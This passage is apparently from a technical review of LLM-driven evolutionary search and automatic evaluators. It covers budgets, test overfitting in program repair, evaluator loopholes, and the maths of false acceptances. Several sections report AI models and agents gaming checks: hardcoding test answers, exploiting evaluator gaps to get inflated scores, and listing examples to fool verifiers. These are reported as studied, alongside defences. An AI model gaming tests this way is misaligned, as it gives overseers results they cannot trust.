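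In the same data, no single way of dividing a budget was best. With about a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, a task about scheduling work for language models, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 rounds. Many short runs make evolutionary search more like best-of-N, because each run starts again without the results of the others.

This experiment compared evolutionary methods mainly with each other. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) then compared them with independent sampling. They sampled 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone and scored them with the same evaluator. Earlier comparisons usually allowed each method the same number of programs. That favours evolution, because its prompts include earlier programs and grow longer during the run. Each evolved program used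 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while each independent sample used about 4,000 to 6,000. Sampling could therefore make nearly six times as many attempts with the same number of tokens.

The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling, so 1 means a tie. The ranges cover the three evolutionary methods.

| Task | Same number of programs | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
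| Heilbronn problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the same number of tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points arranged so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of steps needed to reach a good solution. On the Heilbronn problem, revising a good program keeps producing better results, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt does almost as well. Tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two mathematical tasks showed the same difference between tasks, but results from a third model showed that the size of evolution's advantage also depends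 on which model writes the programs.

Counting tokens reduced evolution's average lead across all 15 combinations from about 9% to about 7%. A much larger correction came from throwing out transaction schedules that scored well by leaving out most of the work. One of these had given AdaEvolve a score five times that of sampling, and AdaEvolve's lead shrank to 2% once such schedules were removed.

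A small percentage improvement can also matter a great deal. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve's record of 593 spheres is less than 0.2% above the old one, and 48 multiplications are only 2% fewer than 49. If evolution beats sampling by 4% on circle packing, that could be enough to turn an ordinary result into a new record. Whether the extra few percent justify a more complicated system depends on how the program will be used.

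The comparison may also understate what evolution can do with more computing. Oved and colleagues could compare the methods only up to the largest budget their pool of samples covered, which used only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. By then sampling had almost levelled off, while the evolutionary methods were still improving. The last doubling of the number of samples raised sampling's best score by 0% to 3.6%, depending on the task.

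### An evolutionary search that made no progress

In some searches, evolution has nothing to build on. In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, Li, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the best published lower bound, 0.3554, on Korenblum's constant, a number in complex analysis whose exact value is unknown. Each candidate was a proof written partly in Lean, and its score was the bound it established. Lean checked the logical steps, and separate software certified the numerical estimates.

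The team ran ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system that uses a language model, for 100 generations with four islands. It evaluated 103 programs, of which 15 failed the checks and 88 passed with exactly the same bound as the starting proof. The model mostly made cosmetic changes and did not try to alter the structure of the argument. The score could in principle take any value, but all the valid candidates tied, so selection could not favor any of them by score.

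Li and colleagues' own system raised the bound to 0.356565. It used one agent to plan an improvement, another to write and repair the proof, and a third to check it. The comparison does not test evolution fairly, because the evolutionary search ran only once, could not use tools and did not have a matched budget.

A better-matched experiment compared independent attempts with attempts that used feedback. Each method tried to reduce a quantity in a proof about Grothendieck's constant from a starting value of 1. The best of six independent attempts reached 0.071. A model that received the checker's output after each attempt and could use it in the next reached 0.004. The full system, whose agents could run and repair their code as they worked, reached 0.0000025. Each method was run only once, but the gaps are large. None of these methods evolved a population, so much of the benefit attributed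 to evolution may come from working on an earlier attempt with good feedback.

Refining an existing proof also has limits. Li and colleagues note that Frank Wikström has since raised the lower bound on Korenblum's constant to 0.4263 by a different method, a gain about 60 times as large as the one from refining the old proof.

### What graded scores offer, and when a population helps

A graded score lets a search keep partial progress, much as a proof search can save lemmas it has proved. If a good program needs several unlikely changes, the search can find them one at a time, as long as each change raises the score.

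Mathematicians often have to design such a score. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve on Rota's basis conjecture, which concerns vectors arranged in a grid. Each row is a basis, meaning a smallest set of vectors from which one can build the whole space, and the task is to rearrange the vectors within the rows so that every column is a basis too. Complete solutions were so rare that nearly every program would have scored zero, so Bérczi gave credit for each valid column. Georgiev and colleagues looked for cylinders that all touch each other. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than counting contacts, which gives no credit for bringing two cylinders closer together. With partial credit, a program can score well without getting closer to the final goal, so the final answer still has to pass the full test.

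A search that only edits its highest-scoring program may get stuck when those edits stop producing improvements. Keeping a population that includes weaker but different programs gives the search other programs to build on. The extra programs can also give the language model ideas. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising several scores at once often improved the one they cared about most. They suggest that programs which do well by different standards make the prompts more varied, which leads to more varied proposals.

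However, variety is not useful in itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing and bin packing. Models that produced more novel candidates did not reach better final scores. The successful ones made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the possible solutions. Novel candidates increased the chance of an improvement only when the search was already concentrated. Part of this is unsurprising, because a run with many improvements usually ends with a high score. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were also old by 2026 standards, so stronger ones may make better use of variety.

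A small trial can show whether independent sampling or evolution suits a new task better. If independent samples reach about the same score as evolved programs with the same number of tokens, evolving a population adds little. If sampling levels off while edits to good programs continue to raise the score, as on the Heilbronn problem, evolution is worth its longer prompts.

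## What does a search exploit when an automatic check is incomplete?

The circle-packing evaluator in the last section was hard to cheat because it calculated the radius itself. Most automatic checks are easier to exploit. A test suite, for example, checks a program exactly, but only on the inputs it contains. Some of the best evidence of how a search exploits incomplete checks comes from automatic program repair, where researchers have inspected the accepted programs by hand.

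### Patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug

GenProg, the repair system that emptied a list instead of sorting it, starts from a faulty program and a test suite. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the others check features that already work. GenProg deletes statements or reuses ones from elsewhere in the program, runs the tests on each new version, and favours versions that pass more of them. When a version passes every test, GenProg reports it as a patch. Its developers reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs in open-source software.

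In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They compared the passing patches with the developers' fixes.

| System | Patches examined | Really pass the tests | Only remove functionality | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
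| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches fixed just two of the 105 bugs.

Faults in the testing code for two programs had let through the 304 GenProg patches that failed the tests. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not that its output was correct. The test script for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of the language, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

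Most of the patches that passed every test were also wrong. Often the failing test was the only one that used the faulty feature, so a patch could pass by removing the feature. One bug in libtiff was a badly written check for numbers that are too large. GenProg's patches deleted the check, which reopened an old security hole that an attacker could use to run code remotely. Patches for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

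Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. GenProg's evolutionary search gained little from its score because most of the bugs had only one failing test. A patch that came closer to a fix scored no higher than the unpatched program unless it passed that test.

GenProg still found no correct patches when it was given better tests. The team repaired the testing code, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the team added tests that exposed those too, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg could not express most of the correct patches. A later system called SPR could express correct patches for 20 of the bugs, and GenProg could express only 3 of those.

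Other repair systems have had the same problem. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports a manual review of 84 patches that passed their tests, of which 11 were correct and 12 were too hard to judge. In one example, the failing test uses a 2 × 2 matrix, so a patch can pass by working only for matrices of that size. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a study of two sets of C programs in which 73–81% of patches overfitted the tests in this way.

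### Why a larger search can find fewer correct patches

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured how rare correct patches are for 69 bugs from the GenProg benchmark, after excluding 36 entries that were deliberate changes to the software. Using SPR and the related system Prophet, they tried 16 different ranges of possible edits. For 45 of the bugs, no range contained a correct patch, and no range contained more than four for any bug. Wrong patches that passed every test were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones. In PHP, such wrong patches were only tens of times as common, probably because its test suite has about ten times as many tests as any of the others.

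A wider range of edits included correct patches for more bugs, but the systems often found correct patches for fewer bugs. The extra candidates took up testing time and made it more likely that a wrong patch would pass first. Suppose a narrow range contains 1 correct patch and 100 wrong ones that pass, while a wider range contains 2 correct patches and 1,000 wrong ones that pass. A system that picks a passing patch at random has a 1 in 101 chance of picking a correct one from the narrow range, but only a 1 in 501 chance from the wider one.

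SPR and Prophet did much better than this because they tried likelier patches first instead of searching in random order. Prophet learns from past human patches which edits tend to be correct, while SPR uses hand-written rules. Prophet's standard search space contained correct patches for 19 bugs, and the first patch to pass the tests was correct for 15 of them, compared with 11 for SPR. The systems needed this extra information because wrong patches could also pass the tests.

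### Superoptimisers can prove what tests only suggest

A superoptimiser runs a similar search with a much stronger final check. It looks for a faster sequence of machine instructions that does exactly the same job as a given piece of code. Henry Massalin introduced the idea in 1987. A later system, STOKE, described in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012), changes the code at random and tends to keep changes that lower a cost. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives the cost of a rewrite R of an original program T as

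cost(R, T) = w₁ × eq(R, T) + w₂ × perf(R)

Here eq measures how much the two programs' outputs differ, perf measures running time, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights on these two terms.

STOKE can estimate eq by running test cases or determine it exactly with a symbolic validator. The validator treats the inputs as unknowns and looks for values that would make the two programs' outputs differ. If it shows that none exist, the programs are equivalent. Tests are fast and give partial credit, so they can guide the search and discard most bad candidates. The slower validator then checks those that pass. A rewrite that goes wrong only when an addition overflows might pass every test, but the validator would reject it.

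Program repair usually can't do the same. In superoptimisation, the original program defines the right output for every input, but in repair the original program is faulty, and the tests may be the only precise record of what it should do. Even in superoptimisation, the proof covers only correctness, not speed. STOKE can estimate running time by adding up the typical delay of each instruction, but a rewrite that scores well on this estimate may not be faster in practice.

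### Loopholes in evolved programs

A language model that reads a long prompt stores intermediate results for each token in a memory called the KV cache. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that decide which entries to discard. Each program returned a list of tokens to keep. The evaluator measured how well the model then did on a set of long-prompt tasks, but it did not check the length of the list.

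In one series of runs, two programs scored 95.6, as high as a model that keeps its whole cache. Each was supposed to put its k best tokens at the end of a list and return only those k, but an edit had removed the last step, so both returned every token. After the team restored that step, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 on the full benchmark with 88% of the cache discarded, compared with 84.6 for the team's best method.

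The second failure came in a longer run of 1,500 rounds. A genuine program scored 90.7 in round 1,073. By round 1,264, a program missing the same step had replaced it as the best, with a score of 95.6. This time the step was in a part of the code that the language model was not meant to edit. Markers in the file showed which part the model could edit, but the evolutionary system, OpenEvolve, did not enforce them, and its standard prompt did not mention them.

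Neither failure required the language model to try to cheat. Leaving out a step like this is an ordinary programming mistake, but here it raised the score, so the search kept it.

Georgiev and colleagues found loopholes in their mathematical work with AlphaEvolve too. One kind arose from conditions that must hold everywhere but that the evaluator tested only at selected points. For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

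f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

equals zero at every one of these points, so it passes, although it is negative everywhere between them. Checking at every hundredth would catch it, but −sin²(100πx) would pass that check as well. A random error is unlikely to fit the gaps this neatly, but a search that gains by going below zero will favour functions that do.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker has no such gaps in its own logic, but the formal statement may still differ from the problem that people had in mind. Take the Erdős–Straus conjecture, an unsolved problem about fractions. It states that for every whole number n of at least 2, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z with

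4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

The Erdős–Straus conjecture says that for every integer n ≥ 2, there are positive integers x, y and z such that 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z. Someone could write this in Lean using natural numbers throughout. Lean's division of natural numbers rounds down, so 4/n becomes 0 whenever n is 5 or more, and 1/2 also becomes 0. Setting x, y and z all to 2 then gives 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. The cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. Lean would be right to accept the proof, but the proof would have no bearing on the conjecture.

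A search over many formal statements picks out mistakes like this because they tend to make a problem easier. Suppose 2% of 1,000 statements are accidentally trivial, and the search proves all 20 of them. If it also proves 2% of the correctly stated problems, which is about 20 more, then about half of the proved statements are wrong, compared with 2% of the statements it started with.

An expert who checks the statements after the search therefore reads about 40 instead of 1,000. A very short proof of a famous problem is a good reason to reread the statement. People can also test a formal definition on cases where they know the answer, although this check is also incomplete.

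### How one inflated score spreads

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes how a single program with an inflated score can take over an evolutionary search. Their system, Vesper, tries to prevent this. It uses coding agents to evolve programs on several separate islands.

Vesper's settings could let a program with an inflated score spread quickly. Each island holds at most five programs. When choosing a parent, Vesper has a 70% chance of drawing from the top fifth by score, which on a full island means the single highest-scoring program. If that program's score is inflated, about 70% of the island's new programs descend directly from it. Any child that keeps the flaw also gets a high score and can push correctly scored programs out of the population. Every 50 programs, Vesper also copies the highest-scoring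 ones to neighbouring islands.

The inflated score does not have to be enormous, because selection here depends on rank. A program that uses a gap in the check to beat the best valid program by 0.001 gets the same advantage as one that beats it by a billion. Separate islands delay the flawed program's spread, and a MAP-Elites archive can protect valid programs that differ from it in length or another recorded feature. Neither method corrects the score, so the search still reports the flawed program as its best result.

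Vesper's task was to place 26 circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. Without a check for cheating, the stronger of the two models tested produced programs with scores above 10 billion. But after Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3, the best remaining score was 2.63599, the same as in the best condition with the check. The experiment shows that false scores can rank first, but not that they stopped this search from finding good solutions. Each condition had only two runs.

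### Do stronger generators find more loopholes?

In Vesper, the checking agent flagged about 8% of the programs from the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, or 17% when the model could look up earlier attempts. It flagged none from the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Those rates depend on the agent's judgment, but only the stronger model produced impossible scores in the runs without the agent, too.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about trains. In a simple example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The model should propose a rule such as "trains with a red car go east". A check that tests only the labels of the given trains also accepts "train0 goes east", which just repeats one of the examples.

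To expose such answers, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and applied the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. GPT-5-mini gave no such lists at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium setting and 84 at the highest. Harder puzzles also produced more of them across the models tested. These results come from one answer per puzzle, so they concern how much a model reasons, not how many candidates a search draws.

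In a separate experiment, Helff and colleagues tested whether the check itself encourages the shortcut. They trained two copies of a model the same way, except that one was rewarded for matching the given labels and the other for answers that still held after the renaming. The first increasingly listed examples, while the second hardly did.

Newer models do not always cheat more. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents hard programming problems in folders where they could read and change the tests. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less often, and across all the models there was no clear trend over time. Gabor and colleagues caution that a stronger model can solve more of these problems without cheating, so it may instead cheat on harder tasks.

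A stronger generator can therefore find more loopholes, but it may also solve more tasks without them. Training and task difficulty both affect which effect is larger. Even with the same generator, a larger search adds risk because rare errors, such as the missing line in the KV-cache programs, have more chances to occur.

### How well do the remedies work?

Adding tests is the most direct remedy. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) cites a study of 998 bugs in which GenProg and RSRepair produced better patches when the tests covered more of the program. The same paper cites work showing that automatically generated tests help prevent patches from breaking working features, but *ARJA* (2017) cites a finding that such tests do not help repair systems produce correct patches. Both findings can hold because the old program can supply the right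 expected outputs for features that work, but not for the one that needs repair.

Held-out tests, which the generator never sees, catch programs that just store the visible answers. Gabor and colleagues hid up to 30% of the tests for each problem. On clearly stated problems, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, passed all the visible tests seven times by hardcoding answers or using a shortcut that doesn't work in general. The hidden tests caught four of these and missed three. They also failed two genuine attempts. Hidden tests from the same source as the visible ones tend to share their gaps, so a shortcut that passes one set often passes the other. Hidden tests also stop being held out once the search uses their results to choose a program.

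Stricter output checks work well against a known loophole. In the KV-cache study, the evaluator now rejects a list of the wrong length as invalid, so a program that keeps everything can no longer win. Sometimes mathematics provides a limit as well. In Vesper's task, the circles cannot overlap, so their total area is at most 1. It follows that

sum of radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

and discarding every score above 3 can never remove an honest packing. But this limit would not catch a program that reached 2.64 by letting circles overlap very slightly. That would be enough to claim a false record, since the best human result is 2.6340 and AlphaEvolve's is 2.6358.

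A stricter check can also lead to more exploitation if it rejects correct answers. Nine of the problems in *EvilGenie* had faulty tests, usually because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers on four of these nine, but on only one of the other 145 problems. When a correct solution can't pass, hardcoding may be one of the few ways left to pass.

Exact arithmetic removes loopholes that come from rounding. Evaluators often allow a small tolerance, such as a millionth, because computers round most numbers. A search can use up that tolerance in every constraint at once, and AlphaEvolve's improvement to the Erdős minimum overlap bound was itself only a few millionths. Exact arithmetic can't fix a check that looks in too few places, though, because −sin²(10πx) is exactly zero at every point tested. For that, the evaluator needs a bound on how much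 the function can change between points. If its slope is never steeper than L and the points are a distance h apart, every x lies within h/2 of a tested point, so

f(x) ≥ (value at the nearest tested point) − Lh/2

Requiring a value of at least Lh/2 at each tested point guarantees that the function is never negative, but the check also rejects some valid functions that come close to zero, unless the points are very close together.

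A second agent that reads the code can look for loopholes nobody listed in advance. In Vesper, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini inspects each scored program, and programs it flags cannot become parents. Inspection uses part of the budget. When the agents could not consult earlier attempts, GPT-5.2-Codex produced 338 programs with inspection and 452 without it. For the smaller model, which never cheated, adding inspection lowered the best score from 2.63586 to 2.62721, though some of this may be chance because each condition had two runs.

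*EvilGenie* gives better evidence that a language model can recognise cheating. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, acting as judges, made no mistakes on the clearly stated problems. But there were only 12 confirmed cases of cheating or improper shortcuts across all the problems, and people reviewed few of the solutions that no method had flagged. The agents were also not trying to get past the judge. If a search keeps only the programs that a judge approves, the judge becomes part of the evaluator, and the search can exploit its mistakes too.

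## How do wrong acceptances limit what more sampling can achieve?

An evaluator that accepts some wrong answers limits how often a search can succeed, even if the search draws unlimited candidates. The limit depends on how the false acceptance rate compares with the generator's success rate. An evaluator that works well on easy problems can therefore be almost useless on hard ones.

### The success formula and its ceiling

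Suppose each candidate is correct with probability p. The evaluator accepts a correct candidate with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, the false acceptance rate. For a single draw, let

a = tp, the probability that the candidate is correct and the evaluator accepts it

s = tp + f(1 − p), the probability that the evaluator accepts the candidate, right or wrong

The search draws N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the evaluator rejects them all, the search submits nothing and fails. The chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − (1 − s)^N, and an accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s. The chance of success is therefore

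S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves this formula and extends it to searches that mix several generators. Resampling with a limit of N draws has the same chance of success, because the first accepted candidate also has probability a/s of being correct.

As N grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and success levels off at the *precision ceiling*, a/s, which is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The table gives examples for an evaluator that accepts every correct candidate (t = 1).

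| Generator's success rate, p | False acceptance rate, f | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.2% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.0% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

An evaluator that accepts 1% of wrong candidates does almost as well as a perfect one with ten draws, but succeeds only half as often as the perfect one with 1,000. Iyengar shows that if an evaluator accepts a fraction f of wrong candidates, these false acceptances lower the chance of success over N draws by at most N × f, so they do little harm while N is much smaller than 1/f. An evaluator that does well in a short trial can therefore fail in a longer search.

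The ceiling can also be written as

a/s = 1 / (1 + f(1 − p)/(tp))

For nine in ten accepted candidates to be correct, the share of wrong candidates the evaluator accepts, f, can be at most about a ninth of tp, where t is the share of correct candidates it accepts and p is the generator's success rate. If the evaluator accepts every correct candidate and the generator succeeds once in 100 attempts, the evaluator can accept about one in every 900 wrong candidates. If the generator succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the limit falls to about one in 90,000.

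The ceiling exceeds p, the success rate of a single unchecked draw, by p(1 − p)(t − f)/s, where t and f are the rates at which the evaluator accepts correct and wrong candidates, and s is the share of all candidates it accepts. An evaluator that accepts correct and wrong candidates equally often therefore adds nothing, however many candidates the search draws. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* gives the formula in an equivalent form.

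The formula applies to one problem at a time and assumes independent draws. Many near-identical candidates would break that assumption. On a benchmark, success is the average over problems with different values of p, t and f. The CodeContests sample tests, for example, accept no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few. Average success can then keep rising long after success on the problems with weak tests has levelled off.

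### Why a weak model cannot always sample its way up to a strong one

HumanEval is a set of short Python programming tasks with tests, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests for the same tasks. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the evaluator and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the extra ones. They did the same with MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

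Weaker models had lower precision ceilings on both benchmarks. In many cases, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so the weaker model cannot match GPT-4o by resampling against these tests, even with an infinite budget.

The wrong programs that passed often had ordinary bugs. Code Llama 7B, asked to sort a list of number words, dropped the repeated ones. CodeGen-6B, asked to return the positive numbers in a list, also cut off their decimals. The original tests missed this because they used only whole numbers. The wrong programs that passed also followed instructions on naming, comments and line length less often than the correct programs did.

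Most of the difference between models came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in this part of the analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. Better tests could therefore bring a weaker model much closer to a stronger one.

In Iyengar's analysis of HumanEval samples from 17 models, stronger generators had higher false acceptance rates, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the point above, because f is the share of a model's wrong programs that pass, while the ceiling depends on the share of its passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model with f = 1.5% is right 10% of the time, and a strong model with f = 31% is right 90% of the time. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes. A false acceptance rate measured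 with one generator may therefore be very different from the rate for another.

### Why a late acceptance is less trustworthy

On a single problem, the hundredth candidate is as likely to be correct as the first. But across problems of mixed difficulty, an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be wrong, because the problem is probably hard.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator solves them on 87% of attempts. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them on 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Applying Bayes' rule after each rejection gives the following figures.

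| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy, if every earlier attempt failed the tests | Chance that the program is wrong, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 2 | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | 3% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 62% |

From the third attempt on, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. Further attempts solve more tasks, but they also produce more wrong submissions. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the search should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should stop after one, and if the harm is ten times the benefit, it is better to make no attempts.

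Stroebl and colleagues also tested this with real samples. A correct submission earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0 and 8 points, and submitting nothing earned 0. Compute use did not affect the score. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With small penalties, the best limit was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, because their share of wrong acceptances rose more slowly. The team could not explain this difference.

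Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. To select good solutions for training a model, they looked for problems on which an automatic check accepted some solutions and rejected others. They grouped these problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, and had people re-mark a random sample of the accepted solutions.

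| Who re-marked the accepted solutions | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% wrong | 35% wrong | 49% wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 12% wrong | 18% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% wrong | 10% wrong | 13% wrong |

The two LLM judges found the same trend but reported at most about half as many wrong solutions as the experts did. A team that used either judge to audit its evaluator would have underestimated how many wrong solutions the evaluator accepted.

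Rao and colleagues explain the trend by treating a problem that first passes on attempt N as having a pass rate of about 1/N. If the false acceptance rate is constant, false acceptances make up a larger share of all acceptances as the pass rate falls. This explanation predicts the direction of the trend but overstates its size. A false acceptance rate that makes 28% of acceptances wrong at two attempts would make all of them wrong by five, whereas the experts found 49% wrong at five to eight. One acceptance in five attempts is a poor estimate of the true pass rate, and the false acceptance rate probably varies between problems.

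More sampling also failed to help the trained model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 21.7% on five mathematics benchmarks after training on pairs of good and bad solutions drawn from two samples per problem. Drawing 16 samples per problem produced three times as many pairs, but the model trained on them averaged 20.7%. The gap is small, and wrong acceptances may not be the only cause. Rao and colleagues argue that learning from solutions the model rarely produces can also make training unstable.

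### When more votes lower precision

Taking the majority verdict of several judges reduces false acceptances if the judges make different mistakes. But a third of wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of Iyengar's eight judges, and these answers are more likely to pass a majority vote than a single judge.

Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability q that a randomly chosen judge accepts it. With enough votes, the majority accepts every candidate with q above one half and rejects every candidate with q below it.

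Let T_k and F_k be the shares of correct and wrong candidates that a majority of k votes accepts. Moving from one vote to k votes lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

This means that voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. A rise in false acceptances is not enough by itself.

Suppose 40% of a generator's answers are correct. Among the wrong answers, 60% would each convince three-quarters of the judges, and the rest would each convince only one judge in 20. A single judge then accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a very large panel deciding by majority vote accepts 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the rest, voting can't increase true acceptances, so the ceiling (the share of accepted answers that are correct) falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel. But if each correct answer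 convinces 60% of the judges, the panel accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% even though the panel accepts more wrong answers.

In the MATH-500 data, going from one vote to nine multiplied false acceptances by 1.052 and true acceptances by 1.026, so the condition holds for the pooled answers. The harm was very small, though. Nine votes lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly moved, and measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. The main drawback was the extra calls.

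On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine votes cut false acceptances by 25% and raised true acceptances by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. The extra votes helped more with 64 candidates because that search was closer to its precision ceiling.

### Picking the top score instead of any accepted answer

Best-of-N submits the highest-scoring candidate, so as N grows, its success rate approaches the share of correct answers among candidates with the very highest scores. That share can be higher or lower than the average precision of all candidates above a threshold.

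Suppose the evaluator's scores fall into three groups:

| Score | Share of all candidates | Share of the group that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.5% | 20% |
| High | 39.5% | 60% |
| Low | 60% | 10% |

The evaluator is useful overall, but it gives a few strange wrong answers very high scores. A single draw is correct 30% of the time. Ten draws rarely include an answer with a very high score, so best-of-10 usually submits one with a high score and succeeds 58% of the time. Success falls to 44% for best-of-100 and 20% for best-of-1,000. Picking at random from all candidates with high or very high scores would make success level off at just under 60% rather than decline.

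Montgomery and colleagues found that real reward-model scores can also favour confident wrong answers as N grows. With 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, picking the highest-scoring solution was right 60.8% of the time, while picking the most common answer was right 66.6% of the time. Combining the two methods worked better. Adding up the scores of all solutions that reached the same answer gave 68.8%, and averaging those scores, with a penalty for answers that few solutions reached, gave 69.1%. One lucky score is then not enough for a wrong answer to win. Both combinations require solutions that can be grouped by final answer, which is difficult for programs, proofs or essays.

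Picking the top-scoring candidate sometimes works well. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that submitting the highest-scoring repair beat every acceptance threshold tested whenever there were at least two candidates. Whether this works depends on the few candidates at the very top of the score range, which are too rare to show up reliably in a small trial. In the example above, a trial of 100 candidates has a 61% chance of missing the very high group entirely. Selecting harder against a reward model can make this problem much worse.

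### Stricter thresholds

If an evaluator gives a score, raising the acceptance threshold usually lowers both f and t. The ceiling rises if f falls by a larger factor than t. The search then needs more candidates, because an acceptance takes 1/s draws on average.

Suppose a generator has a 1% success rate, and a stricter threshold cuts f, the share of wrong candidates accepted, from 1% to 0.1% but also makes the evaluator reject half the correct candidates. The ceiling on the chance of success rises from 50% to 83%, but the average number of draws needed to get an acceptance rises from about 50 to 167. With only ten draws, the stricter threshold lowers the chance of success from 9% to 5%, and it improves that chance only in a larger search.

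In Iyengar's data on software repairs, the best threshold also depended on the budget. With one attempt, it was best to submit it without checking. With two attempts, a lenient threshold was best, and with four or more, a stricter one was.

A threshold may also need resetting when the generator changes. With the same threshold for both generators, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. When Iyengar set separate thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted the 70B version's wrong answers more often. A fixed test suite has no threshold to adjust, so reducing its false acceptances requires better tests.

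### Combining weak evaluators

Another approach is to combine evaluators that each catch different mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduces Weaver, a method for weighting reward models and LLM judges by their estimated accuracy. The success rates of the paper's 33 evaluators differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, yet a simple average gives the worst evaluator as much influence as the best. Weights learned from a large labelled set beat the simple average by as much as 11.2 points, but new tasks rarely have that many labels.

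Weaver estimates the weights mostly from how often the evaluators agree. Suppose half the answers are correct, and two equally good evaluators make independent mistakes. If each is right with probability x, they agree with probability

x² + (1 − x)²

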